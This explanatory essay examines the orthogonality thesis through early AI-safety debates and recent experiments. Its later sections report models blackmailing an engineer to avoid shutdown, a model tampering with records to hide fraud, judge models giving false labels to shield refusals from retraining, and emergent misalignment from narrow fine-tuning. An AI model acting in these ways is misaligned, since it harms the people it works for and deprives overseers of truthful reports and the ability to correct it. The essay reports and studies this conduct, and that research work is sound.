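Bostrom had argued for his thesis only briefly. In *General Purpose Intelligence*, Armstrong defends a narrower version at length. He begins by saying that the thesis is false if taken literally. An agent can't stay highly efficient if its goal is to be much less efficient, and it can't function if it needs twenty years to check what its goal is. He therefore excludes goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence and goals too complex to use. He claims that highly intelligent agents can exist with more or less any other goal.

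Armstrong's theoretical example is AIXI, a mathematical description of an ideal agent that maximises whatever reward signal it receives. No computer could run AIXI, but there are theoretical approximations that work for any reward signal. Armstrong therefore argues that one can pair any measurable goal with a reward and get an agent that pursues the goal extremely well.

An agent that wants reward will solve Bostrom's physics problem of 1997 only while it has no easier way of getting the reward. Yudkowsky warned in 2004 that an AI whose aim was a "reward button" might cover the solar system with ever larger records of its total reward. AIXI therefore shows that a highly capable agent can pursue any reward, which is not quite the same as pursuing any goal in the world. Armstrong's other standard design avoids this difficulty by scoring outcomes directly with a utility function, which programmers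 could replace without changing the planning.

Armstrong then argues that anyone who denies the thesis must accept that there is some goal, G, that no efficient real-world machine could have. They must also accept that a being with unlimited intelligence and time that wanted G would fail to design such a machine, and that a human society would fail even if it spent a million years and vast resources trying. No training or evolutionary pressure could ever produce one either. He calls these "extraordinarily strong claims". He acknowledges that they all follow from the first, so they aren't separate pieces of evidence. A philosopher who had proved that great intelligence brings goodness would accept them all, but without such a proof, the list shows how much she is asking others to believe.

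Some of the claims are also easier to accept than others. A society might work hard for G because a powerful being had threatened to destroy it otherwise. Its final goal would then be survival, and it would drop G once the threat was gone. Armstrong answers this by putting the threat inside the machine. One part checks progress towards G and punishes the rest of the AI when there isn't enough, so the rest works for G to avoid punishment. The whole system then pursues G steadily, much as a company may pursue profit with employees who care only about their wages.

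Machines with bad goals could be possible even if people were unable to build them. Armstrong admits that his arguments do not prove that people could build them, though he thinks they make it more likely. For human-level AI, he relies on the range of human motives, from saints to serial killers, and assumes that if people can build such an AI at all, they can give it any goal that some person has had. For superintelligence, he describes two ways the thesis might fail. There might be large classes of goals that no superintelligence designed by people could have, or all such superintelligences might end up with one of a few goals. People usually mean the second when they say that a superintelligence would discover morality.

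He thinks smarter agents are very unlikely to converge on a few shared goals. For that to happen, designers with immoral aims would have to fail every time they tried to stop their machine from becoming moral, even if they had advance warning. He also quotes an online commentator who asked how good a chess computer would have to be before it started feeding the hungry. He adds that if designers often fail to give machines the goals they intended, one would expect the resulting goals to vary widely unless something made them converge.

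His best argument concerns an oracle, a superintelligence that only answers questions. Suppose a human-level AI that wants paperclips asks the oracle what each of several possible actions would lead to, then takes the one that leads to the most paperclips. Together they form a superintelligent paperclip maker. Any superintelligence must already be able to predict the results of its actions, so anyone who denies that this would work has to say that the ability disappears when it is used for a different goal.

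The pair can still choose only among plans the weaker AI thinks of, unless the oracle also proposes plans, which requires a description of the goal. That description is easy to write for paperclips and hard to write for human happiness, so the argument works best for crude goals. Bostrom similarly thought that an AI with a simple goal would be easier to build than one with human values.

### Possible, lasting and likely

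People have used the separation to support at least three conclusions, each stronger than the one before it.

| Conclusion | What it needs besides the separation |
|---|---|
| A highly intelligent agent with bad goals is possible | Nothing more |
| Such an agent could keep its bad goals as it improves | It judges redesigns by its present goals, predicts their effects well enough, and can restate its goals in new concepts |
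| The agents that people actually build are likely to be like this | The usual ways of building AI miss the intended goals, the errors are harmful, and nobody corrects them in time |

The orthogonality thesis implies that a superintelligence could have a bad goal. That possibility is enough to refute the claim that people can safely build a superintelligence with any goal because it will find the right ones for itself.

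The claim that the agent could keep its goals is about how a mind changes over time. The thesis describes agents at one moment, so it doesn't show whether one kind of agent can develop into another. Armstrong says he is not trying to show that goals and intelligence can vary freely as an agent develops. The arguments about goal preservation fill this gap, but only for agents that reason in the required way. In a comment under *My Naturalistic Awakening*, Roko granted that an agent that maximises a utility function would not knowingly change that function, but said he had seen no evidence that self-modifying minds tend to become such agents.

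The chance of a bad superintelligence depends on how people build it. Suppose engineers could build any of 10,000 designs, and 9,990 of them have disastrous goals. A design chosen at random would almost certainly be a disaster. A method that found one of the ten good designs nine times in ten would reduce the risk to 10 per cent, even though there would be just as many bad designs. Conversely, if only ten of the 10,000 designs were bad, a training method that happened to favour those ten could still produce one of them most of the time.

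Bostrom himself gives reasons why the goals of a real superintelligence might not be random. Its designers might succeed in giving it the goal they chose. If they made it by copying a human brain, it might inherit that person's motives, unless the copying or later enhancement corrupted them. He also warns in a footnote that the thesis does not imply that it would be easy to give a superintelligence any particular goal, including one that respects people. Armstrong thinks the thesis is of practical use to designers mainly as a warning that high intelligence alone will not guarantee good goals.

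A strange goal also has to be dangerous before it matters much to anyone else. Bostrom's companion thesis, instrumental convergence, is that agents with very different final goals will tend to want some of the same means, such as staying in existence and keeping their goals. Armstrong adds power to the list. So even a superintelligence with a harmless-sounding goal, such as only wanting to count the sand on Boracay, might want more computers to check its total and might want to keep people off the beach. How far it would go depends on whether a slightly more certain count is worth the trouble to it, which depends on the details of its goal and on how much people could do to stop it.

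## What were the strongest objections to separating intelligence from morality?

Some critics of the separation have argued that a mind becomes moral by becoming intelligent. Others have argued that a mind cannot learn without values, so nobody can choose its intelligence and its values independently. Bostrom claims only that a highly intelligent agent with bad goals is possible, so showing that people are unlikely to build one would not refute him.

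### Honesty as the best policy

In 1998 Lorrey proposed the rule that an AI should pursue its own long-term rational self-interest, and he expected this to make the AI moral as well. He argued that the choices that serve an agent best in the long run also harm others least.

Yudkowsky replied that this was "exactly wrong". He said Lorrey was imposing his own capitalist moral prejudices on the AI, and that the rule was a coercion if the AI couldn't have thought of it by pure logic. He would let the AI use self-interest as a rule of thumb that it could overrule, but he wanted no basic rules at all, "not even to serve the truth".

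Yudkowsky attacked Lorrey's rule, not his prediction. At the time, Yudkowsky also expected a superintelligence to turn out moral, so he had little reason to dispute the prediction. It often holds for people. Suppose a shopkeeper makes $3 on each honest sale to a regular customer, or $10 by cheating him once, after which he never comes back. If she expects four visits, honesty earns her $12, which is more than she would make by cheating. A clever shopkeeper will see this sooner than a dull one, but she will also see that it is profitable to cheat a tourist who is leaving town tonight. She uses her intelligence to work out when honesty is profitable, and that depends on how much she needs the customer.

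J. Storrs Hall made a much fuller case in his essay "Ethics for Machines" (2000) and his book *Beyond AI* (2007). In the book's chapter "The Age of Virtuous Machines", he pointed out that people's genes have hardly changed in forty thousand years, yet people have gone from tribes of a few hundred, more or less constantly at war, to societies that live in relative peace across a continent. He reasoned that their ideas must have improved, and concluded that people have become better mostly because they have become smarter.

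Hall supported this by pointing out that criminals tend to have lower IQs than other people. He also cited World Bank figures from 2006, according to which high-income countries had $439,063 of wealth per person, including $353,339 of intangible wealth such as education, skills and the rule of law, while low-income countries had a total of $7,532 per person. Hall took this to show that lying, cheating and stealing benefit people only in the very short term, and thought that smarter people are more likely to understand this.

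The crime figures are weak evidence, because clever criminals are harder to catch, and Hall himself says that most career criminals are poor as well as less intelligent. The wealth figures suggest that a society gains a great deal when its members can trust one another, but they don't show how such a society treats outsiders. Hall also counts what a culture has learned about right and wrong as part of being "smarter", so his claim has the same weakness as Yudkowsky's early one, which counted wisdom as part of intelligence.

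Another of Hall's examples counts against him. Psychologists at Newcastle University ran an honesty box for coffee and changed the picture above the price list. They collected nearly three times as much money in weeks when it showed a pair of eyes as in weeks when it showed flowers, though the coffee drinkers' intelligence had not changed. Hall thought this showed how crude the human sense of honesty is, and hoped that machines would have a better one. But it also suggests that people are honest partly because they feel watched. Hibbard had made a similar point in December 2002, when he said that human altruism depended mostly on social pressure and that very powerful people could escape it.

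### An agent that need not cooperate

Hall himself acknowledged the difficulty in a passage headed "The Bad News". He wrote that AIs might differ in ability far more than people do, and that an early lead might help one of them acquire resources. Evolution would then no longer select for AIs that return favours.

Hall's answer was the economic law of comparative advantage. Suppose you can make eight widgets or four doohickeys in an hour, while your neighbour Joe can make only one of either. In an eight-hour day you make 64 widgets, Joe makes 8 doohickeys, and you give him 12 widgets for all of them. You now have 52 widgets and 8 doohickeys, which would have taken you eight and a half hours to make alone. Joe has 12 widgets, which would have taken him twelve hours. You both gain, even though you are better at making everything. Hall concluded that AIs would always benefit from trading with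 us.

His arithmetic is right, but he compares trading with Joe only with leaving Joe alone. You could also take Joe's workshop. Trading with Joe saves you half an hour a day, long enough to make 4 widgets. If you could put a copy of yourself in his workshop, it would make 64. Robbing him is therefore more profitable unless you lose more than 60 widgets a day to fighting, punishment or guilt. People can't copy themselves, but an AI could, and the more powerful it was, the less it would lose by fighting. Even among people, empires that understood trade very well have often taken land instead.

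Hall's better defence was that no AI would get so far ahead. He estimated that only the ten or so largest supercomputers of the time could run an AI with roughly human abilities. The first AI that was good at computer science would only add one more scientist to the field. He thought it most likely that a decade would pass between the first general, self-improving AIs and AIs significantly more capable than humans, and that no single group would control what happened during that time. An AI that cheated would then face others as strong as itself. It also wouldn't die of old age, so it could expect to spend a very long time trying to hide what it had done.

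This makes Hall's optimism depend on slow progress, whereas Yudkowsky had told designers to plan for a takeoff of weeks or hours. Even if progress is slow, the AIs may come to need one another much more than they need people. Hall imagined communities of honest machines that would find humans the most selfish and self-deceiving of all thinking creatures. Such machines might refuse to deal with us, he wrote, "and we would deserve it". Fairness among the AIs would then protect people no more than fairness among neighbours protects Leitl's ant colony three streets away.

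Hall hoped to start AIs off with traits that would survive any amount of self-improvement, such as a knowledge of economics and game theory. An AI would be unlikely to see forgetting economics as an improvement. But that knowledge is useful for any goal, and a powerful AI could use it to work out which promises it can safely break.

He did not think intelligence was enough by itself. He wrote that an AI without a conscience would be "a superhuman psychopath", and that someone would almost certainly build one, probably within twenty years. He therefore accepted that a highly intelligent agent could have bad goals. His argument is about what is likely in a world of many similarly powerful AIs, if their makers give enough of them a conscience at the start.

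The computer scientist Scott Aaronson made a related argument in a 2023 blog post. He granted that a superintelligence might care only about paperclips, just as a brilliant person might care only about heroin, but he thought it usually took some effort to separate a mind's intelligence from its goals to that degree. His point, too, was about which minds are likely. He suggested that if knowledge did nothing to improve values, people would be wrong to think education makes anyone better. But teachers work with children who already have some feeling for others. A lesson about slavery may change what a child does because she minds that people suffered. A pupil who didn't mind would learn the same facts and might conclude only that slavery was profitable.

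### If there are moral facts

Hall and Aaronson argued from what has happened to people, but moral realists, who believe in an objective morality, have an argument that might apply to every mind. Matthew Adelstein made it in a 2023 online essay, "The Orthogonality Thesis is Not Obviously True". If there are moral facts, a mind much better than ours at finding facts should be able to find them, and it might give up its goal if it discovered that the goal was worthless.

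*Against Coercion* (2026) makes a similar, explicitly conditional case. It argues that if moral truths are real in the way mathematical truths are, there is "a decent chance" that humans and AI will agree about them. It adds that if a future AI is also a genuine moral agent, it will adopt objective values whether or not its designers want it to.

The argument depends mostly on what "genuine moral agent" means. *Against Coercion* itself observes that moral laws differ from physical laws because agents can break them, which is why we praise and blame one another. If a genuine moral agent can knowingly do wrong, an AI might be one, know all the moral truths, and still do wrong. If the phrase means an agent that acts on the moral truths it knows, the conclusion follows only by definition, and the realist would still have to show that every highly intelligent machine must be such an agent.

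If she could show that, she would refute the thesis, whereas the other objections here would at best show that bad superintelligences would be rare. But the comparison with mathematics doesn't help her explain motives. Someone can understand the proof that there are infinitely many prime numbers without wanting to find one. For her argument to work, anyone who understood moral facts would have to be motivated by them, and strongly enough to override every other desire. Internalists hold something like the first part of this, but their usual account of weak-willed or irrational people leaves room for a mind that isn't motivated.

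A critic might object that a mind that never asks whether its goal is worth pursuing is stupid, however well it plans. *Architectural Wisdom* (2026) rejects a similar claim, that wisdom is simply intelligence with more computing power and better data. On its account, intelligence accepts a goal and pursues it efficiently, while wisdom governs whether the goal deserves to be pursued. An AI could therefore pursue a goal flawlessly without ever considering whether it should.

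*Architectural Wisdom* relies partly on Bostrom's thesis to distinguish intelligence from wisdom, arguing that the thesis would be false if intelligence implied wisdom. A realist who already thinks the thesis is false will agree and see no reason to change her mind. The paper also notes that researchers have benchmarks for intelligence but can at best study wisdom case by case. It would therefore be hard to check whether machines become wiser as they become more intelligent.

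### Intelligence that comes with values

*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) objects to the separation on evolutionary grounds. It calls the paperclip story highly unrealistic because the story assumes that intelligence and values are absolutely separate. In living things, perception, learning and reasoning all evolved, and what an organism learns depends on what it needs to survive and flourish. A bee, for example, learns which flowers have nectar and ignores many other facts about the garden.

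This seems right about bees and people, but values in this sense need not be good. A cat's intelligence involves values as much as ours does, and a cat's values lead it to kill mice. The argument also concerns minds that evolved, and engineers may build minds in other ways. It gives some reason to doubt that a real AI would care only about paperclips, because whatever process made it intelligent would probably have given it other concerns too, though those might not include people.

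*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) states the thesis in a form that avoids the objection. It claims that training an AI to be very good at finding means to ends doesn't guarantee that it will have any particular final goal, such as human welfare, the objective moral good or an aversion to power. That could be true even if every intelligent mind must have values of some sort. To refute it, a critic would have to show that such training does guarantee a particular final goal.

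### Values that drive learning

Bill Hibbard also thought that values and learning belong together, but for a more technical reason. In reinforcement learning, a system tries various actions, receives a score for the results, and becomes more likely to repeat whatever scored well. In effect, the system values whatever earns a high score. But results can come long after the actions that caused them. A chess player who loses on move 60 may have made her mistake on move 12. Working out which action deserves the credit or blame is called the credit assignment problem.

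On 12 December 2002 Hibbard told Yudkowsky that a system needs a model of the world to solve this problem well, and that it can then also use the model to plan. He concluded that planning and reasoning about goals emerge from learning, and that values drive the learning. He thought animal brains had evolved in the same order, from simple reactions to learning and then to imagining events that weren't happening.

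Yudkowsky doubted this, but was more concerned about where morality would come from. He thought human altruism came from very specific pressures. Our ancestors argued about one another's motives and were not very good at deceiving one another, so they benefited from having motives they could defend. An AI would have no such history. Programmers might be able to give it the moral complexity that this history produced in people, but he did not think that complexity would arise from reinforcement alone. Hibbard answered that human ethics, for all its complexity, grows out of emotions and social life. He argued that machines that valued human happiness would develop their own ethics from that value and from their dealings with people.

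On 26 May 2003 Hibbard added that an AI's first values must be simpler than "universal altruism" and must be something it can recognise without language. "Universal altruism" is a phrase in human language, and an AI can't understand language until it has learned to connect words with experience, as people connect the word "horse" with the look, sound and smell of horses. It needs values in order to learn those connections. Hibbard suggested starting with the signs of happiness in people's faces, voices and body language, which he thought machines could soon learn to recognise.

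This is a good objection to any plan that begins by giving an AI the supergoal of Friendliness. Yudkowsky had partly conceded the point on 10 May, when he agreed that a theory of Friendly AI was unfinished until it specified how to teach the AI. But Hibbard's argument shows only that a learning machine must start with some values. It could learn just as well if it started by valuing a company's profit.

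In *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI* (2003), Hibbard warned that corporations would build AIs that valued profit, and governments would build AIs that valued political and military power. He called for a public movement to make them do otherwise and a government agency to monitor AI development. Two days later he wrote that AIs with values for military victory "may end up killing lots of people", so he plainly didn't expect the AIs' intelligence to prevent this.

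A member called Durant wanted an AI that could reason about why it had its values and derive them again if necessary. Hibbard replied on 16 May that "values can only be derived from other values". He argued that a superintelligence would understand value systems very well, as part of having an accurate model of the world, but would already need some values to choose between them. On 26 May he considered the worry that an AI devoted to human happiness could never be more intelligent than humans, and answered, "Values and intelligence are independent." Hibbard was one of Yudkowsky's most persistent critics, but he agreed with him that intelligence doesn't guarantee goodness.

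Hibbard feared that selfish organisations would succeed in giving AIs the values they wanted, while Yudkowsky thought such organisations would fail and destroy the world by accident. He wrote that anyone fighting over an AI's values was "fighting over who gets to commit suicide". Both fears would make little sense if intelligence brought good values with it.

### The smiling faces

The best-known part of the dispute between Hibbard and Yudkowsky concerned a proposal from Hibbard's 2001 journal article, which Yudkowsky later quoted at length. Hibbard suggested first building fairly simple machines that learned to recognise human happiness. Engineers would then hard-wire the result into more intelligent machines as their basic values. These machines would learn to do whatever made people happy, and their primary emotion would be unconditional love for all humans.

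On 29 May 2003 Yudkowsky objected that an AI could satisfy such values by drugging everyone, or with "quintillions of tiny little micromachined mannequins". He argued that the AI would seem to work perfectly until it was powerful enough to replace people. Hibbard replied the next day that only a crude system that responded to whatever was in front of it would behave like that. An intelligent mind, he said, would learn that people are happy in the long run when they have friends, freedom, enough to eat and a loving family, and unhappy when they are lonely or addicted to drugs. He compared such a mind to a baby, who starts out liking warmth and milk and comes to love its mother. He wrote that the sound of happiness in his wife's voice moved him, but that he had never thought of replacing her with a doll and a tape recording.

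In a draft book chapter circulated in 2006, Yudkowsky asked whether Hibbard's AI would cover the galaxy with tiny molecular pictures of smiley faces. On 5 June Hibbard objected that by the time anyone could build a superintelligence, it would recognise human expressions better than people do. Hibbard (2006), in *Reply to AIRisk*, called the example contradictory because its AI was intelligent enough to control the galaxy but too unintelligent to tell a smiley face from a human one.

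Yudkowsky answered on 12 June that telling two things apart is different from sorting them the way somebody wants. Suppose programmers show an AI three pictures of smiling people, marked good, and a dozen pictures of dogs, cats, boats and a car, marked bad. Years later it comes across a tiny molecular smiley face. It can tell that the face is not a person. But it could have learned to favour either smiling people or anything shaped like a smile, since both rules fit every picture it was shown. It cannot work out from the face which rule its programmers had in mind.

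Hibbard's charge of contradiction therefore fails. The AI can want more of the tiny faces without believing anything false about them, just as a man can prefer the smell of coffee to the taste without being mistaken about what coffee is for. Hibbard's experience with his wife doesn't support the charge either. He used his intelligence to find out what would make her happy because he already loved her. An AI that wanted only the sound of a happy voice could learn just as much about her and still choose the tape recording.

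By 2004 Hibbard had changed his design so that the AI would keep learning what happiness was, guided by whether people agreed with it. Yudkowsky replied that it might then build tiny loudspeakers that chirped their agreement. In 2006 Hibbard listed more precautions. The AI would count the dead as unhappy as possible, so that it had no reason to kill unhappy people. It would combine people's happiness by a method such as averaging, so that it gained nothing merely by increasing their number. It would also give more weight to unhappiness than to happiness. Yudkowsky compared all this to rearranging deck chairs on the *Titanic*.

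He didn't explain why in detail, but some invented figures show the problem. Suppose the AI mistakenly counts tiny smiling faces as people, each with a happiness of +1. It kills all eight billion humans, who then count as −100 each, and makes a hundred billion billion faces. The average is still almost exactly +1, higher than any human society could expect to reach. If the AI doesn't count the faces as people, the same rules give it a strong reason not to kill anyone. So the precautions work only if the AI already counts the same things as people that Hibbard would.

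Yudkowsky later illustrated the point in *Magical Categories* with a story about the US Army. Researchers trained a program on 50 photographs of camouflaged tanks in forest and 50 of forest without tanks. It then sorted another 100 photographs correctly. But it did no better than chance on the Pentagon's own photographs, because the researchers' pictures of tanks had all been taken on cloudy days and the program had learned to recognise clouds. Yudkowsky said that he had never traced the story to a source and that it might not be true.

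His argument doesn't depend on it. There are 16 possible black-and-white pictures made of four dots, and since each could count as a smile or not, there are 65,536 ways of sorting them. Labeling ten of the pictures still leaves 64 ways of sorting the other six. If the pictures are 256 dots wide and 256 high, there are 2 to the power of 65,536 of them, and no set of examples could cover more than a tiny part.

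The count shows that the examples alone can't settle the matter, but not that an AI will settle it badly, because a learning program doesn't choose at random among all the rules that fit. Yudkowsky himself said that the result depends on how the AI generalises. If AIs generalise roughly as people do, most of the strange rules will never come up. Hibbard remained hopeful about this. In the *Muehlhauser Hibbard Dialogue on AGI* (Muehlhauser and Hibbard, April 2012), he called an argument by Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon overly pessimistic about machines learning human values, since humans are good at learning what other humans value.

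Yudkowsky also worried about a problem that better learning would not fix. An AI that learned exactly what Hibbard meant by a human smile might still fix real people's faces into permanent smiles and make copies of them. The mistake would then lie in making smiles its goal, not in how it understood them. Both men accepted that a superintelligence could have terrible values, so they disagreed only about how likely Hibbard's method was to produce one.

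### Goals that have to be learned

The philosopher Steve Petersen found grounds for hope in the difficulty that worried Yudkowsky. In *Superintelligence as superethical*, Petersen (2016) pointed out that even "maximise paperclips" is a vague goal. It doesn't specify whether staples count, or paperclips 20 nanometres long, or paperclips in a computer simulation. It also doesn't specify whether an object is still a paperclip if there is no longer any paper, or anybody to use it. Programmers can't answer every such question in advance, so a superintelligence with a complex goal will have to learn what the goal is. Petersen argued that if it can learn its goal, it can also reason about it.

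He had to answer Bostrom's 1999 question to Brown about what standard a mind could use to improve its deepest goals. He answered that it could use coherence, meaning how well all its beliefs and aims fit together. Dickens's Scrooge, for example, comes to value good cheer over money. Even if Scrooge always wanted to be happy and only found a better way, "happiness" is so vague that finding out what it consists of is hardly different from finding a new goal.

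Coherence alone doesn't make anyone good. Petersen cites the philosopher Allan Gibbard's example of a perfectly coherent Caligula who wants as much suffering in the world as possible. Petersen therefore added that a mind that plans ahead needs its future selves to share its goals. His example is Hortense, the philosopher Sharon Street's version of Parfit's man who doesn't care about future Tuesdays. She books painful operations for Tuesdays to save money on anaesthetic. But she knows that when Tuesday comes she will be horrified and cancel, so she has to consider hiring thugs to drag her to the hospital. Her present and future selves conflict so much that she hardly seems to be one person.

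Software can be copied, which blurs the line between an AI's future self and its descendants. Petersen argued that if the AI wants its successors to carry on with its goals, it should recognise that it is itself the successor of its designers, and that their goals are relevant to its own. It can work out that they wanted paperclips for holding paper together, so it will make useful ones. Its designers are in turn connected with other people, with no sharp point where the connection stops. The AI will end up trying to reconcile everyone's goals, and he thought this is plausibly what ethical reasoning is.

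The weakest step in Petersen's argument is the one from successors to predecessors. A woman saving to buy a boat has a reason to want her future self to keep saving, because otherwise she won't get the boat, but this gives her no reason to take up again what she wanted when she was six. Likewise, an AI's own goals give it a reason to care what its successors want, but it needs a further reason to care what its designers wanted. Yudkowsky's 2001 design supplied one by building the AI to treat its goals as an approximation to something its programmers were trying to describe. Much of Petersen's reasoning could hold for such an AI, but one built differently may understand exactly why people wanted paperclips and still choose some other way of making its goal precise.

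Petersen puts the chance that superintelligences will automatically be ethical at about 30 per cent, because his argument depends on several plausible claims all being true. He thinks Bostrom already accepts five of them, and the sixth is his own claim about predecessors. If the six claims were independent and each 82 per cent likely, the chance that all were true would be about 30 per cent.

Petersen also allowed for an exception. Somebody might be able to specify a paperclip's alloy, shape and permitted range of sizes exactly, and build a superintelligence whose goal was to make as many of those as possible. It would have nothing left to learn about its goal, so learning about that goal couldn't lead it to ethics. He suspected that a mind with such a simple goal might be impossible, but he couldn't rule it out, and he wrote that if one were possible, "we would still be in serious trouble".

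## What do today's AI systems show about capability and values?

Petersen was arguing about a machine that nobody had built. Companies have since built large language models, which can hold a conversation, write software and carry out long tasks on a computer. Engineers first train such a model to predict the next piece of text in an enormous body of human writing, including a great deal about right and wrong. They then train it further, with examples and scores, to be a helpful and harmless assistant. Researchers can test whether the model acts in line with that moral writing.

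### Knowing and doing

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) surveys models that act as agents, using tools such as email and files instead of only answering questions. It reports that models can give moral judgements in line with several ethical traditions, though they tend to be more rigid than people. It also describes a "knowing-doing gap", in which models that score well on tests of moral judgement can act destructively once they work as agents and their goals conflict. Bostrom had allowed for such a gap in 1998, when he separated knowing what is good from caring about it.

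The best-known experiments come from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. In 2025 its researchers tested models from many developers in fictional offices, where some blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* reports that Claude Opus 4 did so in up to 96 per cent of runs, and that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has had a perfect score on the same test.

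Newer models are usually also more capable, so the improvement alone can't show whether they behave better because they are more intelligent. Anthropic's training experiments help to separate capability from good behaviour. Its researchers trained one model on examples of an AI resisting temptations much like those in the tests, and the model's rate of bad conduct fell only from 22 to 15 per cent. When they rewrote the answers to include the AI's reasoning about its values, the rate fell to 3 per cent. They got the same improvement from a much smaller set of examples in which the AI only advises a user who faces a moral dilemma.

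Yudkowsky had wanted programmers to explain to an AI what its goals were for, and these results give him some support. The model may not have been persuaded, though, because the explanations served as training material, and training can change a model whether or not it accepts any reasons. The results also show that engineers can change a model's conduct a great deal without waiting for a more intelligent model.

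A perfect score may also be a poor guide to behavior outside the test. Claude Sonnet 4.5 almost stopped blackmailing people in tests after training on similar scenarios, but it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations much more often than Opus 4.5 and later models. Anthropic concedes that its audits can't yet rule out a Claude model choosing to do something catastrophic.

In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) looked for new failures in newer models from six developers. In one fictional scenario, the founder of a failing company asks his AI assistant to help him hide a payment to himself. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 tampered with the company's records in 13 of 20 runs. In a neighbouring run, it pointed out that the notice he wanted to send would mislead investors and refused to send it, so it could evidently recognise the problem. But in the run that Lynch and colleagues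 describe most fully, it never wrote that it was concealing fraud, so it may have failed to put together the evidence it had.

Another experiment gives clearer evidence that a model could identify the right answer. Lynch and colleagues collected 18 records of a Claude model refusing an instruction on ethical grounds, and asked other models to judge whether it had followed the instruction, which it plainly had not. In one version of the prompt, they told the judge that its developer would use the label "non-compliant" to discourage such refusals in future models. In another, they said the developer would use the label "compliant" to do this.

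| Judge | Wrong labels when the right label would discourage refusals | Wrong labels when the wrong label would discourage refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 85.6% | 16.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 74.4% | 3.3% |

The records and the correct answer were the same in both columns. Some judges wrote in their reasoning that the model had refused, then returned the wrong label because of how the developer would use the right one. Written reasoning may not reveal what produced an answer, but the difference between the columns doesn't depend on that reasoning. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave a wrong label in 26.7 per cent of calls even when the judges could decline to give one.

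These judges returned a false label to protect conduct they treated as right, like a juror who acquits a guilty man because she thinks the law is unjust, so they don't much resemble Bostrom's wicked genius. The experiment is better evidence about goal preservation, since the judges acted to keep a value in later models. But Lynch and colleagues chose cases that Claude models tend to treat as morally important. Judges from four other developers gave wrong labels in only 1 to 14 per cent of calls, and might have given more on cases that those models treat as more important.

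### A narrow lesson with broad effects

If values are independent of ability, it should be possible to change a model's values without changing its ability much. Betley and colleagues came close to doing this by accident in 2025. They trained OpenAI's GPT-4o to write insecure code and found that it then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

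At OpenAI, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) reproduced the result in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*. They trained GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, each paired with an insecure answer, then gave it 44 unrelated prompts, such as asking what it would do as ruler of the world. Training on bad advice about health, law and other subjects had the same effect, but training on good advice did not. A model trained on bad advice about car maintenance, for example, suggested robbing a bank when asked for quick ways to make money.

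The change is broad, but most of the models' answers are still acceptable. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) reports misaligned answers in 26.8 per cent of cases after narrow medical training, 34.5 per cent after financial training and 27.3 per cent after sports training.

It is harder to say how much ability the models kept. Wang and colleagues cite another group's finding that fairly small models could give misaligned answers 40 per cent of the time while staying 99 per cent coherent. But coherence here means only that an answer makes sense, and a model could lose some of its skill at mathematics and still write sensible sentences. Better evidence comes from how easily the change can be undone. About 120 examples of secure code removed almost all the misalignment, and a similar amount of correct health advice reduced it to 0.5 per cent. That few examples could hardly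 have restored a large body of lost knowledge, so the model had probably kept most of what it knew.

That supports the independence of values from ability, at least in present models. But it fits badly with the idea that a mind keeps its goals in a separate module. A programmer could change one entry on RatioBot's list of values without touching the rest. If GPT-4o were built like that, training it to write insecure code should have changed only what it did with code. But the training also changed its advice about money and its plans for ruling the world.

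Wang and colleagues explained this by comparing the model's internal activity before and after the training. They used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks that activity down into many separate features. The feature with the strongest effect, which they named "toxic persona", is most active when the model processes speech by morally questionable characters. Strengthening it made an ordinary GPT-4o give malicious responses, and weakening it made the misaligned versions behave better.

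On their account, a model learns to imitate many kinds of character from human writing. Someone who deliberately gives dangerous advice about brakes is also the kind of person who might recommend a bank robbery. Training that rewards the bad advice strengthens this whole character, because that is an easy way to make the model give more bad advice.

Later work supports parts of this account. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found similar features in four other models. Strengthening one of these features in a well-behaved model made up to 62 per cent of its answers misaligned. They also searched a million web documents for text connected with the features and found recurring stories of villains and domination. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) describes finding the relevant part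 of a model's internal activity before the model received the narrow training. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) reports that a model's activity before that training can help predict which of its later answers will be bad.

Goals in these models therefore look more like those Yudkowsky wanted in 1999, spread throughout what the AI knows. But they are still separate enough from that knowledge for researchers to greatly alter a model's conduct by strengthening a single feature. The bad values are also strikingly familiar. The models behaved like villains from human stories, presumably because they had learned from those stories, and none started wanting paperclips or grains of sand.

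### Do values become more coherent with scale?

An agent with stable goals should rank outcomes consistently. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested this by asking 23 models to choose between two outcomes at a time, drawn from a list of 500 that included receiving a pet parrot and AIs gaining the right to own property. They looked for circles of preference like the one that kept Omohundro's traveller driving between three cities. Random choices would produce a circle in a quarter of all sets of three outcomes, but the largest models produced one in less than 1 per cent.

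Mazeika and colleagues concluded that coherent values emerge as models grow. Other researchers have tested this in ways that make it harder for a model to look coherent:

- Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, took outcomes from the same list and wrote better and worse versions of each. Someone who would rather have a park than a museum should still choose the park if it is a nicer park. They checked whether each model became steadily more likely to choose an outcome as it improved through seven versions. With time to reason, GPT-5.4 passed in 58.6 per cent of comparisons, while the smaller GPT-5.4 Mini passed in 74.3 per cent.
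- Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, made 20 models start work on the tasks they chose. More capable models had fewer circles in their choices among questions to answer, with a correlation of −0.67. In choices among professional tasks, the link became weak and statistically uncertain once they left out models that strongly favoured whichever option came first or second.

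The test by Ajayi and colleagues is strict, because a single small dip anywhere in the seven versions counts as a failure. They ran each comparison only 20 times, so one different answer could move a rate by five percentage points. But this doesn't explain why the smaller model outperformed the larger one on the same test. They also found that letting a model reason before it answered mattered more than its size. GPT-5.4 Nano, the smallest of the three, rose from 25.3 to 58.2 per cent when it could reason. Advanced models may therefore seem to have a more settled character partly because they think more carefully about each question.

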